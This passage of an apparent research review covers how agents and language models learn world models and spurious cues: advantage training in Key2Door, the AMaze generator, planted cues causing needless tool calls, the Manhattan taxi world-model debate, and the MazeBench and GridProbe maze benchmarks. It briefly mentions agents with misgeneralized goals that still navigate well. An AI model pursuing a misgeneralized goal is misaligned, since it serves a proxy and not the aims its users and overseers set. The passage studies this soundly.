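Key2Door shows the difference between training on Q and training on advantages. Reaching the door earns 1 with the key and 0 without it. Suppose an agent takes account only of its location. Even if it moves at random, it has the key on 83.2% of its visits to the square beside the door. Stepping towards the door from there has a Q of 1 with the key and 0 without it, so training on Q reinforces the step when the agent has the key but doesn't discourage it when the key is missing. The average value of that square is 0.695, so the advantages are 1 − 0.695 = 0.305 with the key and 0 − 0.695 = −0.695 without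 it. Training on advantages therefore discourages the step when the key is missing, and the advantage is larger in magnitude in that rarer case.

In the Frozen T-Maze, Key2Door and a third small world, agents trained on advantages and agents trained on Q both did well on their usual routes, but only those trained on advantages did well when forced off them. In the T-Maze, agents trained on advantages kept using the signal throughout the maze, while those trained on Q largely ignored it after the start. Standard versions of PPO already use advantages, but most rescale them in each batch of training data. Suau found that this rescaling removed the benefit, which may explain the failures in the earlier study. Larger batches helped agents trained on Q in the other two worlds but made little difference in the T-Maze.

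It is less clear why the T-Maze agents improved. Those trained on advantages also kept taking varied routes, and this alone could have kept the signal necessary to remember. Suau cautions that all three worlds were designed to expose this problem and that the method does not guarantee that an agent will learn the true causes.

### Setting how often signs mislead

Most of these experiments compare a cue that always works with one that has stopped working. *AMaze* (Godin-Dubois, Miras and Kononova, 2024) presents a maze generator that also allows intermediate levels of reliability. The agent sees only its current cell, any sign in it, and the direction it came from. A "clue" at a junction points the right way. A "trap" replaces a clue and points towards a dead end. A "lure" stands in a corridor and points backwards or into a wall, so the agent can see at once that it is wrong. The experimenter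 sets the probability of traps and lures separately.

Godin-Dubois and colleagues also calculate how varied and how deceptive each maze is. Their measure of variety, which they call surprisingness, is the entropy of what the agent sees on the best route:

S = −Σ p(i) log₂ p(i),

where p(i) is the share of steps on which it sees input i. If it sees four different inputs equally often, S is 2. A similar measure for deceptiveness counts only misleading signs. With these figures, a tester can check whether two mazes that differ in their traps are otherwise comparable.

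Their own experiment compared three ways of training agents. Some agents trained on one hard maze in four rotations, some on mazes that gradually became harder, and some on mazes that a person chose during training. All trained for the same total number of steps. On 18 test mazes, the median success rates with PPO were 32.6%, 61.8% and 66.7%, respectively.

A single wrong turn can ruin a run, so Godin-Dubois and colleagues also listed every possible input and checked the agent's response to each. The median scores on this test were much closer, at 71.5%, 75.5% and 74.7%. Nearly all the agents handled corridors and lures correctly, and their mistakes came at junctions with clues or traps. The large gap in maze completion therefore doesn't mean the agents differed as much in how well they read signs. The input test also has a weakness, because it includes situations an agent may never have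 met in training.

AMaze is better suited to studying trust in signs than to studying spatial reasoning. In this experiment, each type of sign had its own numerical value, so an agent could learn to follow one value and avoid another. Because the agent observed only its current cell, it had no need and little opportunity to represent the layout of the maze.

### Irrelevant cues and tool use

Language model agents can pick up planted cues in much the same way. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, to answer questions using web search and a Python interpreter. They used 500 factual questions, which usually benefit from search, and 500 mathematics problems, which usually benefit from Python. In each training run, they added one irrelevant piece of text to all the questions of one type, such as a label resembling a web index entry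 at the start of every factual question. The reward depended only on the final answer.

The test used matched pairs, giving the agent each mathematics problem with and without the cue. The table shows how often the agent searched the web on problems from the same source as the training problems (DeepMath) and on simpler word problems (GSM8K).

| Cue added to factual questions in training | DeepMath, with cue | DeepMath, without | GSM8K, with cue | GSM8K, without |
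|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web-index label | 22.6% | 2.7% | 40.1% | 0.9% |
| Instruction to put the answer in tags | 23.4% | 1.7% | 9.5% | 0.0% |
| "Reference" tag | 9.5% | 1.8% | 21.3% | 1.2% |

The cues changed the model's search rate by less than 2 percentage points both before training and after training on the same questions without the cues. The association must therefore have come from training with the cues.

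A tester who looked only at the answers could easily have missed the extra searches. On GSM8K, the web-index label raised the search rate by 39.2 points, but accuracy was 83.0% with the label and 84.4% without it. The agent could search unnecessarily and still solve the problem, just as the cheese agent could head for the corner and still collect its reward.

In the reverse experiment, Yang and colleagues added cues that looked like computer code to the mathematics problems, then tested whether these cues prompted needless use of Python on factual questions. The effect was only 1.4 points larger, at most, than after training without the cues. The researchers suggest that an agent associates a cue with a tool only once it can use that tool well. During training, the agent's accuracy on factual questions rose from about 45% to 75%, while its accuracy on mathematics stayed at 45–50%.

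The meaning of the cue also mattered. When the code-like cues were on the factual questions instead, the search rate on mathematics rose by at most 3.5 points, even though the agent had learned to search. But search was the only tool it learned to use well, so the experiment can't separate skill with a tool from other differences between search and Python.

Yang and colleagues also varied how often the answer-tag instruction was paired with search in training. On DeepMath, the instruction raised the search rate by 21.7 points when the pairing held in all the training examples, by 11.7 points when it held in 80%, and not at all when it held in 70%. That looks like a threshold, but they trained only one agent for each condition, so its exact position is uncertain.

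Finally, they had another language model judge whether each tool call was necessary and subtracted 0.5 from the reward for each unnecessary call. The cues then changed the search rate by no more than 0.3 points, and overall accuracy in mathematics did not fall. However, these agents had almost stopped searching on mathematics problems, with or without a cue. Problems on which a search is sometimes useful would be a harder test of whether the cue still influences the agents.

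## The Manhattan taxi model: detours and the map inside

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, used taxi rides through Manhattan to test whether a model that gives good directions has worked out the street layout. Their models had read only lists of turns, whereas agents in a maze can usually see at least some of the walls. Nearly every turn the models chose was legal, but the researchers concluded that none of the models had recovered the street map. In September 2026, three other researchers examined the inside of one of these models and reported finding a highly accurate map.

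### Learning a city from lists of turns

Vafa and colleagues represented Manhattan as 4,580 intersections connected by 9,846 streets. They wrote each ride as a line of text giving the start, the destination, the turns as compass directions (such as N or SW) and an end marker. They trained transformers, the type of neural network behind today's language models, to predict the next item in each line. The models received no map or coordinates, and the intersections had arbitrary labels.

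Vafa and colleagues made three sets of training routes. For the shortest-path set, they took the start and end points of real taxi rides and computed the shortest route between them, which gave 2.9 million routes. They made the noisy set of 31 million routes the same way, but first lengthened streets at random to imitate traffic. The random set had 91 million routes and used no taxi data. Each route was a random walk of up to 100 steps from a random intersection, and its destination was wherever the walk stopped.

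The models then gave directions between pairs of places that were not in the training data. Between 96% and 99% of their routes were valid, and 97% of the shortest-path model's routes were the shortest possible. When the researchers gave the models part of a test ride, the next turn each model ranked highest was legal nearly 100% of the time.

### Why legal turns prove little

Vafa and colleagues use a simplified Connect-4 to explain why the last figure is weak evidence. Players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full, and a move is illegal only if its column is full. Suppose each column can hold 1,000 discs and a program picks columns at random, without tracking the board. If all column heights from 0 to 1,000 are equally likely, a given column is full in only 1 of 1,001 cases, so the program would score 99.9% on a test of whether single moves are legal.

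Legal moves are harder to guess in Manhattan. A typical intersection has two exits out of eight possible directions, so a random direction would be legal only about a quarter of the time, and an untrained model chose a legal one 3% of the time. The trained models had certainly learned something. But a model can confuse two intersections that have the same exits and still choose a legal turn, and the error has no visible effect until the model reaches a point where the streets beyond them differ.

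Vafa and colleagues prove that a model that perfectly predicts the legal turns after every possible route has recovered the whole map. But they point out that a model can predict single turns almost perfectly without recovering anything close to the map, so they designed two metrics that test predictions more than one turn ahead.

### Compression and distinction

The metrics compare which continuations of a ride are legal with which ones the model accepts. Let q be a state, meaning the taxi's current intersection and its destination, and let s be the route so far. Lᵂ(q) is the set of continuations from q that are legal on the true map. Lᵐ(s) is the set of continuations that the model accepts after s, meaning those in which it gives every turn a probability above a threshold ε, here 1%. The model has recovered the map if Lᵐ(s) = Lᵂ(q) for every state q and every route s that leads to it.

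The compression metric takes two routes that lead to the same state and checks whether the model accepts the same continuations after both. The distinction metric takes two routes that lead to different states and checks whether the model tells them apart correctly. Both use the "boundary", which is the set of shortest continuations that separate one case from the other. Bᵐ contains those that the model accepts after route s₁ but not after s₂, and Bᵂ contains those that are legal from state q₁ but not from q₂. Then

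precision = |Bᵐ ∩ (Lᵂ(q₁) \ Lᵂ(q₂))| / |Bᵐ|

recall = |Bᵂ ∩ (Lᵐ(s₁) \ Lᵐ(s₂))| / |Bᵂ|

where the bars count the members of a set, ∩ means "also in" and \ means "but not in". Precision is the share of the model's distinctions that are real, and recall is the share of real distinctions that the model makes.

This example counts only the next turn. Suppose intersection P has exits north and south, and intersection Q has one exit, east. The true boundary, meaning the turns that are legal at P but not at Q, is north and south. A model accepts north, south and west after a route to P, and east and north after a route to Q, so its boundary is south and west. Precision is 1/2 because south is in the true boundary but west, which is illegal at P, is not. Recall is also 1/2 because the model's boundary includes south but misses north, which the model accepts at both intersections.

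For compression, suppose that both routes lead to P, and the model accepts north, south and west after one but only north and south after the other. The model should accept the same turns after two routes to the same state, so the extra west makes the precision 0 for this pair. If the turns had matched, the precision would have been 1. The compression score is the average of these precisions over many states.

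There are too many continuations to check them all, so Vafa and colleagues sampled 30 complete continuations after one route and checked every turn in them after the other route. A single turn below the threshold fails the pair, so the score depends heavily on how long the continuations are. Suppose each turn has an independent 0.1% chance of falling below the threshold. With continuations of 17 turns, a pair has 30 × 17 = 510 chances to fail, and 60% of pairs pass. With continuations of 85 turns, it has 2,550 chances to fail, and 8% pass.

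### The scores

The table also gives the accuracy of a linear probe that read the taxi's current intersection from each network's internal activity.

| Training routes | Legal next turn | Probe accuracy | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Shortest | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Noisy shortest | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
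| Random | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The model trained on random routes could tell different states apart almost perfectly, but it treated two routes to the same state alike only half the time. The other two models did badly on everything except the older tests. The noisy and random models were the same size, and the noisy model was trained on more tokens in total (about 8.4 billion, counting repeats, against 4.7 billion), so the amount of training is unlikely to explain the gap between them. Variety in the routes probably mattered more.

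The compression metric is strict, but a transformer can do well on it. Vafa and colleagues also applied it to two models trained on Othello games. The one trained on artificially generated games scored 0.98, and the one trained on championship games scored 0.00.

The scores also depend on the threshold. When Vafa and colleagues lowered it from 1% to 0.01%, the random-route model's compression score rose from 0.50 to 0.79, while both of its distinction scores stayed at 0.97 or above. They point out that no threshold gives a perfect result, since at 0.0001% compression reaches 0.99 but distinction recall falls to 0.11. Even so, a compression score of 0.79 would have made the model's failure look much milder than 0.50 did.

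### The reconstructed map

Vafa and colleagues also tried to draw the map implied by each model's directions. They asked for 6,400 rides between random places and traced each one on the real map. Whenever a ride took an illegal turn, their program added a new street in that direction, choosing the nearby endpoint that let the ride continue the longest. The resulting map for the random-route model has streets labelled northwest that run east, and others that would need flyovers.

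A model with a perfect map might also produce a strange drawing if it made a few errors, so the researchers added a control. They took rides from the true map and relabelled a turn in some of them to match the model's error rate. The drawing made from these rides stayed much closer to the real Manhattan.

The control rules out isolated copying errors, but not every mistake that a model with a good map could make. If a model loses track of the taxi's position and continues as if from somewhere else, the program will try to join the two places with a long false street. Relabelling one turn doesn't reproduce this error, because the rest of the ride still continues from the right place.

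### Forced detours

The detour test is a counterfactual test. At each step, with a fixed probability, Vafa and colleagues replaced the model's turn with another legal one that still left a way to reach the destination in time. A driver who knows the streets would find a new route. In a harsher version, they chose the legal turn to which the model assigned the lowest probability. The figures below show the share of rides that were still valid in that version.

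| Training routes | No detours | 1% of turns | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 0.99 | 0.66 | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Noisy shortest | 0.96 | 0.64 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Random | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.51 |

Rides in the shortest-path set average about 38 turns. At a detour rate of 1%, roughly a third of rides that long would include at least one detour, and about a third of all rides at that rate failed. A single detour was apparently enough to make most of the affected rides fail.

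The random-route model, by contrast, completed every ride when the testers overrode a tenth of its turns, and failed often only when they overrode three quarters. With randomly chosen detours at that rate, 74% of its rides were valid. Vafa and colleagues attribute this fragility to an incoherent world model, but the table alone can't show whether the model lacked a good map or failed to use one.

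### Looking for the map inside

In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) looked for the map in the internal activity of the random-route model. This model, a transformer, processes text in a series of 48 layers, and its activity at each layer is a list of 1,600 numbers. For each intersection, the researchers averaged this activity over many visits and subtracted the overall average. The result is a direction in the space of activity that serves as a code for that intersection.

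To read the taxi's position on a new ride, they found the intersection whose average activity was closest to the current activity. At layer 18, this method was at least 90% accurate for 99.6% of intersections. A simple readout of the codes also predicted the latitude and longitude of intersections it had not been fitted on, accounting for 98.8% of the variation in each. On an untrained network, it accounted for about half, so the readout finds some apparent geography even without training.

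To find out whether the trained model uses these codes, Beckmann and colleagues edited its activity, in what they call a teleportation test. They chose two intersections, X and T, that are each one turn away from the destination but need different turns to reach it. They let the taxi drive to X, then changed the activity h at layer 11:

h ← h + 1.5u(T) − 1.5u(X),

where u is the code for an intersection. If the model uses the code to locate the taxi, it should now choose the turn that is right at T. It did so in 93.0% of 200 cases, compared with none without the edit and 8.0% when the researchers used the codes of random intersections. In a larger test covering 4,202 intersections, the edit worked in more than half of the cases for 94.0% of them.

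A map must also include how places connect, so Beckmann and colleagues tested whether the model had learned which places the streets connect. In the street steering test, they inserted the code for one intersection, gave the model a turn, and measured which intersection's code grew most. Out of 4,516 candidates, the correct next intersection ranked first for 76.6% of 8,934 streets and in the top five for 93.3%. They replaced the rest of the ride with average activity, so the model could not get the answer from the history of a particular route.

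They also trained a linear probe for each direction to predict, from ordinary rides, which intersection a turn would lead to. For starting points not seen in training, the probes found the right intersection in 89.2% of cases. When the researchers shuffled the answers, accuracy fell to 0.03%. The probes' success is somewhat ambiguous because the codes also contain geographic information, so a probe might find the next intersection partly by picking a location a little further north or east. The steering test avoids that problem by making the model itself take the step.

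But in a smaller model that Beckmann and colleagues followed through training, the steering test's top-five score fell from 59.3% to 32.2% in the later stages while the probes kept improving. They suspect that the test's artificial set-up came to suit the model less well, so they treat a high score as good evidence that the model represents streets but a low score as inconclusive.

Finally, Beckmann and colleagues found a two-dimensional pattern of activity that works as a goal compass. They could read the direction of the destination from it with a median error of 18.1°. When they set the compass to another direction, the taxi went that way. When they removed it, the share of rides that reached a destination 18 to 32 turns away fell from 94% to 23%, but more than 99% of turns were still legal. Removing a random pattern of the same size had no such effect. Making legal turns and heading for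 the destination evidently depend on different parts of the network. Similarly, an agent with a misgeneralized goal can still be good at finding its way.

### How a good map could produce bad rides

Beckmann and colleagues attribute the illegal turns to overlap between the position codes rather than to an inaccurate map. There are more than 4,500 codes, but 90% of the variation among them lies in only 244 dimensions. The codes can't all be independent in so small a space, so activity that represents one intersection also partly activates the codes of others. This arrangement is called superposition.

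Overlap does little harm while the signal for the true position is strong. Suppose the signal has strength 450, and the most similar wrong code picks up two thirds of it, or 300. Ordinary noise of around 50 is unlikely to close the gap of 150. If the signal falls to 170, the wrong code picks up about 113, and the same noise can easily close the gap of 57. The model may then choose a turn that is legal at the wrong intersection.

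Many of these slips go unnoticed because the codes of intersections with the same legal exits tend to lie close together, so the intersection that the model confuses with the true one often allows the same turns. The model also reads its position from several earlier points in the ride, which helps it recover.

The signal becomes especially weak when the taxi has made at least 60 turns and is still at least 20 turns from its destination. Random training routes rarely contain this situation, because half of them end within nine turns of where they began. It accounts for 0.1% of positions on ordinary rides and 5.4% on rides between random places, the kind Vafa and colleagues used for their map. Yet 57.4% of the departures from the street network on rides between random places happened in this situation.

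Beckmann and colleagues ran 10,000 rides with the harshest detours and found that 63.6% ended at the destination, 25.6% included an illegal turn and 10.7% stopped in the wrong place. A single forced turn did not disturb the position code more than a turn the model generated itself. The damage came from repeated forced turns, which kept pushing the taxi away from its destination and onto routes unlike those in training.

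They tested the compression metric by changing only the destination. For each of 60 intersections, they fixed two 12-turn routes that ended there and moved the destination progressively farther away. The score fell from 0.983 for the nearest destinations to 0.167 for the farthest, although the researchers could still read the correct intersection after both routes in 99.8% of cases. This suggests that the score depends on more than whether the model recognises that the routes reached the same intersection. Illegal moves also rose from 0.06 to 9.18 per thousand, and the typical continuation grew from 17 turns to 85. The earlier calculation shows how much length alone can affect such a score.

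Beckmann and colleagues also made correctly located taxis take illegal turns by weakening the position signal and adding noise. Removing the noise just before an illegal turn lowered the turn's probability by 63% to 90%, depending on the type of failure. On the detour rides, random edits of the same size lowered it by at most 9%.

### Why reading the map was not enough

Vafa and colleagues had already used a probe to read the taxi's position from all three models. The probe was 91% accurate for the shortest-path model and 99% accurate for the random-route model. Decoding alone would suggest that these two models track position about equally well, even though the shortest-path model fails after almost any detour.

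Beckmann and colleagues found the same problem when they examined the shortest-path model themselves. A probe read the intersection correctly 92.3% of the time, but when they used the probe's directions for the teleportation edit, the model chose the expected turn in only 20.5% of cases, against 2.5% without an edit. Codes made by averaging were less accurate for reading (53.9%) but more effective for editing (35.5%). The probe's accuracy alone could have led them to credit the model with a working sense of position that it hardly seems to have.

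One reason is that a probe is itself a small learning system. It may find a way to compute the answer from the activity even if the network never does. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019) introduced a control for this, in which researchers train a second probe on arbitrary labels that only the probe can have learned. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of methods for studying networks' internals, gives the resulting measure:

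selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

A probe with 92% accuracy on the real task and 90% on the arbitrary one has a selectivity of 2 points, so most of its accuracy could come from what the probe learned in training rather than from the network. High selectivity makes it more likely that the information is in the network, but doesn't show whether the network uses it.

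A network may not use information that a probe can decode from it, and may use information that a probe decodes poorly. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, studied a network trained to count objects in pictures. In its final layers, probes could decode the count with over 90% accuracy from the parts of the network that represent objects, but replacing the activity in those parts with activity from another picture did not change the network's answer. In the middle layers, the same replacement did change the answer, even though probes decoded the count poorly from those parts.

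Research on maze-solving transformers also moved from reading models' internal activity to editing it. In *Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers*, Ivanitskiy, Spies and colleagues (2023) gave models a maze as a text list of connected cells and showed that linear probes could reconstruct the maze from activity at a single point in the text. This evidence was correlational, and editing the activity along the probes' directions did not successfully change the models' routes.

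*Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks* (Spies, Edwards and colleagues, 2024) instead used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that separates the model's activity into many components, only a few of which are active at once. Some components represented a connection between two particular cells. Switching one on could make the model plan a route through an opening that was not in its maze, which shows that the model used it to choose a path. Adding connections worked better than removing them.

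Spies and colleagues also found a likely reason for the earlier failure. In one of their two models, each connection involved a component of its own and another shared by all connections, so an edit along a single probe direction would have disturbed both. All the removal tests failed in that model, but only because they required longer maze descriptions than it could handle. A failed edit is therefore weak evidence that a network does not use the feature being edited. These models had an easier task than the taxi model because their prompt contained the whole maze, while the taxi model had to learn Manhattan's streets in training.

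Successful edits can also be misleading. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) show in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that common methods, including edits based on average differences, often push activity into states that the network never reaches by itself. Such a state can activate normally idle pathways and produce the expected behaviour for the wrong reason. The teleportation edit is open to this objection. The random-code control shows that the choice of intersection matters, but not that the network would reach the edited state by itself.

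The unedited rides provide some independent support for the overlap explanation. In one type of failure, the model took an illegal turn even though the true intersection's code was still the strongest. That turn would have been legal at the intersection with the strongest wrong code in 55% of cases, compared with 32% for a random intersection. The overlap explanation predicts a difference in this direction.

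### Weighing the two arguments

The detour test shows that none of the three models reliably finds a new route under heavy interference, which matters to a passenger whatever the cause. It also shows that performance differs greatly between training sets. But the test is poor evidence that the random-route model's map is garbled, since that model performed perfectly when only a tenth of its turns were overridden. A model whose map had badly wrong streets should have had trouble with those detours too.

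Part of the disagreement is about what it means to recover a map. Vafa and colleagues define recovery by the routes a model accepts, and the random-route model still falls short by that definition. The compression result also remains valid as a description of the model's behaviour. A pair of routes fails only when the model accepts a turn after one and rejects it after the other, so the earlier route must still be affecting its predictions, even if both routes produce the same reading of the taxi's position. But Vafa and colleagues also describe the model's implicit map as incoherent, and the evidence from inside the network makes a garbled internal map unlikely.

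Beckmann and colleagues' explanation is convincing for many of the illegal turns, but it may not account for all of the failures. When they strengthened the correct position code throughout each ride, the share of rides between random places that had no illegal turns rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, eliminating about two thirds of the failures. Success on the detour test rose only from 63.1% to 71.9%, about a quarter of the way to a perfect score, and compression rose from 0.524 to 0.691, about a third of the way. The edit may have been too crude to restore the position fully. Some of the remaining failures could also come from the choice of direction or the decision to stop.

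A model that loses its place on a long ride also has a real spatial weakness, because keeping track of position is part of navigation. A person with a good map would not expect to forget which corner they were on because the destination was far away. But the reply changes the diagnosis, and therefore the likely remedy. If the model has already learned the streets, training it on long rides to distant places might help more than teaching it the streets again.

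For the models trained on shorter routes, the behaviour and the internal evidence in the reply both point to a poor map. Using the averaging method, Beckmann and colleagues could reliably read only 12.7% of intersections in the shortest-path model and 17.1% in the noisy one, compared with 99.6% in the random-route model. In their runs of the harshest detour test, the shortest-path and noisy models succeeded on 0.0% and 0.2% of rides. Both had a goal compass that could steer them, so they had learned something about direction. Their low scores for streets (23.5% and 12.2%) are harder to interpret, because the same kind of probe had trouble reading even the current intersection.

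Later models trained on the same random routes suggest that limited training caused some of the fragility. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) trained a smaller transformer for six passes through the data, instead of the single pass Vafa and colleagues had used. With random detours on 75% of turns, 85% of its rides were valid, compared with 74% for the original model. Valid rides rose to 95% when they also trained the network to predict its own next internal state.

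Their results also give a reason not to substitute compression for the detour test. One of their models had a compression score of 0.32, half the plain transformer's 0.65, yet it did slightly better with detours, at 87%. Beckmann and colleagues found that a small model early in training had a compression score of 0.404 when only 1.8% of its rides stayed on the streets. This is possible because a model can pass the compression test by accepting the same wrong turns after both routes.

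## MazeBench and GridProbe: the same maze as a picture and as text

A model that receives the whole maze with the question doesn't need the stored map that the taxi model needed, but it has to read the maze correctly before it can plan a route. Vision-language models, which take images and text and answer in text, can fail at either stage, and a single score doesn't show which. Two benchmarks from 2026 try to separate the stages by giving models the same mazes as pictures and as text. Changing the format leaves the model with every fact it needs, whereas the controls in MultiNet and VSI-Bench took away the text descriptions and the videos, respectively.

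### MazeBench

*From Pixels to BFS* (Rodríguez Salgado, 2026) introduced MazeBench, a set of 110 computer-generated mazes drawn like scenes from an old video game. The model must output whether the player can reach the treasure, the length of the shortest route and the moves along it. Ten very hard 20×20 mazes form a separate set, so the main scores are out of 100.

Several groups of mazes act as controls. Eight are empty or nearly empty, with straight routes, and a model that fails them probably can't read the picture. In each of six matched pairs, the two mazes have the same layout, but only one has traps, which are squares the player can't cross. In each of five more pairs, a wall surrounds only one of the mazes. Twenty-eight of the 100 mazes have no route.

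The results table combines scores for mazes with and without traps, which makes the matched pairs less useful. At medium reasoning effort, GPT-5.4-mini solved 6 of the 12 trap mazes, six of which have traps and six of which don't. It could have solved all six without traps and none with them, or three of each, so the total doesn't show whether the traps made the mazes harder.

A response counts as correct only if all three answers are right and the moves match one of the shortest routes on a stored list. The list stops at 50 routes per maze, which could penalise correct answers on open ground, where a player can go four squares right and four down in 70 ways.

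GPT-5.5 did best, solving 96 mazes at medium effort and 92 at low effort. GPT-5.4 solved 91, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 79, and Claude Opus 4.7 solved at most 31. These models had a reasoning budget, an allowance of text they could generate before answering. Without one, GPT-5.5 solved 15, and the other models tested that way solved between 2 and 12.

### What a fixed answer would score

MazeBench also reports how often each model correctly judged whether a route exists. Of the 100 mazes, 72 have a route, so a program that always answered "reachable" would score 72%. GPT-5.4 without reasoning scored 71%, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 71% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 70%, so these results don't show that the models can spot impossible mazes.

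GPT-5.4 without reasoning behaved much like that program. It called 25 of the 28 impossible mazes reachable, so it got only 3 of them (11%) right. Its other 68 correct answers must have come from the 72 possible mazes, a rate of 94%. The average of the two rates is 53%, hardly better than the 50% it would get by giving the same answer every time. By contrast, GPT-5.5 scored 99% at medium effort, so it must have recognised at least 27 of the 28 impossible mazes.

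A weakness of the main score is that a program that always answered "unreachable" would be credited with solving 28 of 100 mazes, because an impossible maze has no route to list. That is more than any model solved without reasoning, and close to Claude Opus 4.7's scores of 29 and 31. Opus 4.7 was clearly not doing this, because it judged reachability correctly 72% to 74% of the time, while the program would be right 28% of the time. Still, a separate score for mazes that have a route would be easier to interpret.

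The same applies to the very hard set, where three of the ten mazes are impossible. The four that GPT-5.5 got right were those three and one of the seven with a route.

### Copying the picture into a grid

Rodríguez Salgado also examined how the models reached their answers. In the part of their reasoning that they wrote out, Claude models first described the picture row by row as a grid of walls and open squares. They then tried a route, backed up when they hit a wall, tried another and compared lengths. Rodríguez Salgado likens this to breadth-first search, a standard algorithm that finds every square one move from the start, then every square two moves away, and so on, but the written traces are less systematic.

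The first step often went wrong. Opus 4.6 read a 5×5 maze as 7×7, an 8×8 maze as 10×10 and a 9×9 maze as 11×11. Each time it added two rows and two columns, perhaps because it counted a frame around the maze. It then searched a grid that didn't match the picture.

Rodríguez Salgado concludes that all the models use this method, including the successful ones. For GPT-5.5 the evidence is indirect, because its full reasoning is not visible. It solved more mazes with a larger budget, as one would expect if it was searching step by step, but many other methods also benefit from more computation. Its six failures on the very hard mazes are mixed evidence too. Only two ran out of space. In three others GPT-5.5 gave the right length with a route that was not on the list, and some of those routes could have been correct, since a large grid can easily have more than 50 shortest routes.

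The prompt may have encouraged the models to work this way, so Rodríguez Salgado also tried telling them to trace the route by eye, without converting the maze into a grid or searching it step by step. GPT-5.4 solved 17 of 20 mazes with these instructions and 19 of 20 with the usual ones, too small a difference to mean much. Sonnet 4.6 began listing rows despite these instructions.

The most informative control was to give the model a correct text grid instead of the picture. Opus 4.7 rose from 31% to 90%. Sonnet 4.6 rose from 2% to 80% with low reasoning effort, and it scored 6% on pictures without reasoning. Both models could evidently search a maze well, and their picture scores reflected trouble reading it.

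For the OpenAI models, Rodríguez Salgado draws the opposite conclusion. GPT-5.4 without reasoning solved all eight nearly empty mazes but only 1 of 15 in the group where walls filled a quarter of the grid. Rodríguez Salgado attributes this difference entirely to planning, which goes too far because a nearly empty maze also has few walls to misread. Giving GPT-5.4 the text grids, still without reasoning, would be a better test.

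### Is searching in text a shortcut?

Rodríguez Salgado argues that these high scores are misleading because a model that copies a maze into text and tries routes one after another is using brute force, whereas a person perceives the layout and traces the way through in seconds. The model's method also uses many tokens (the short pieces in which models process text). GPT-5.5 at low effort used 1,096 tokens for each maze it solved, and Gemini 3 Flash used 15,171.

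However, MazeBench has no human results, and other research suggests that people also solve mazes in steps. Semizer, Yu and colleagues (2025) note in *Effects of maze appearance on maze solving* that solving a maze in one's head usually takes more than a glance, and that branches make it harder because people have to remember which ones they have ruled out. According to the review *Thinking in spatial terms*, people and monkeys take longer when the path is longer or has more turns.

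Eye movements support the same conclusion. In *Modeling Human Eye Movements with Neural Networks in a Maze-Solving Task*, Li, Watters and colleagues (2022) recorded where 14 people looked as they found the exit of a maze. They compared these records with the gaze of three neural networks. One was trained to look at the exit as soon as possible, one to follow an imaginary ball rolling along the path, and one to do a mixture of both. The network that followed the ball moved its gaze most like a person. But each maze had a single unbranched path, so we can learn little from the experiment about how people choose between routes.

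Human planning still differs from a written search. Semizer and colleagues point out that people can use peripheral vision to see some of the path ahead, which should make them more efficient than someone checking one square at a time. *Gaze dynamics prior to navigation support hierarchical planning* cites several studies in which people divided a route into smaller problems instead of searching it move by move. Speed is a poor guide to these differences. In *How attention simplifies mental representations for planning*, people solved 95% of a set of grid mazes in under 20 seconds, and GPT-5.5 at low effort averaged 13.5 seconds on MazeBench, though the mazes were different.

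Computer science gives another reason not to dismiss written search. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, which limits how much it can compute before it produces its first word. According to *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), standard transformers can't determine whether two points in a network are connected if they have to answer at once. Writing intermediate steps gives them more computing power. *Let Me Think!* (2025) explains that the limit on connectivity depends on a common but unproved conjecture in complexity theory.

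That limit concerns networks that can grow without bound, so a model of fixed depth shouldn't be expected to solve mazes of every size without writing anything. The limit doesn't rule out solving a 5×5 maze that way, and *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (2025) cites nearly perfect results from leading models on small networks. Written search can be a general method. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) proves that a transformer with only two layers can learn depth-first search, which follows one branch to its end before trying the next, and apply it to networks it has never seen.

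Whether the method is a shortcut depends on what the test is for. A model that searches a correct grid is using the positions of the walls and the connections between squares, so it should pass a counterfactual test that closes an opening on its route. Solving the maze by written search should therefore count as success if MazeBench is used to test planning. But MazeBench doesn't work as a test of whether a model can plan directly from what it sees, because the model can copy the picture into text and search that instead.

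A search program of a few lines would also score 100% on the text grids, and few people would say that it understands space. It would therefore be a mistake to read too much into the score. A model that searches well has shown that it can carry out a useful algorithm on a small, fully visible map, but it could still be poor at judging distances in a room or remembering the layout of a building.

### GridProbe: four questions before the puzzle

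*Lost in the Grid* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) divides the problem more finely. Its benchmark, GridProbe, uses Sokoban, a game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets but can't pull them, so one careless push into a corner can make a level impossible. A second version removes the boxes and leaves an ordinary maze. Each game has 225 levels, and each level comes as a picture and as a text grid with the same information.

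Before attempting the puzzle, the model answers four short test questions, called probes. The first asks what is in a marked square, and the second asks for the square's row and column. The third gives one move and asks what will happen, for example whether the player will walk, push a box or hit a wall. The fourth gives 5 to 20 moves and asks for the player's position after each. The model then has to solve the level, either by writing the whole plan in one reply or by playing up to three moves per turn and seeing the new board after each turn.

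For each task s, Zhang and colleagues define the visual cost as

Δ(s) = accuracy with text − accuracy with pictures.

Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, a small open-weight model, gave the right row and column for 83.3% of squares in text and 23.3% in pictures, a difference of 60 percentage points.

Zhang and colleagues then assign each model one main weakness, or bottleneck, using rules that they apply in order:

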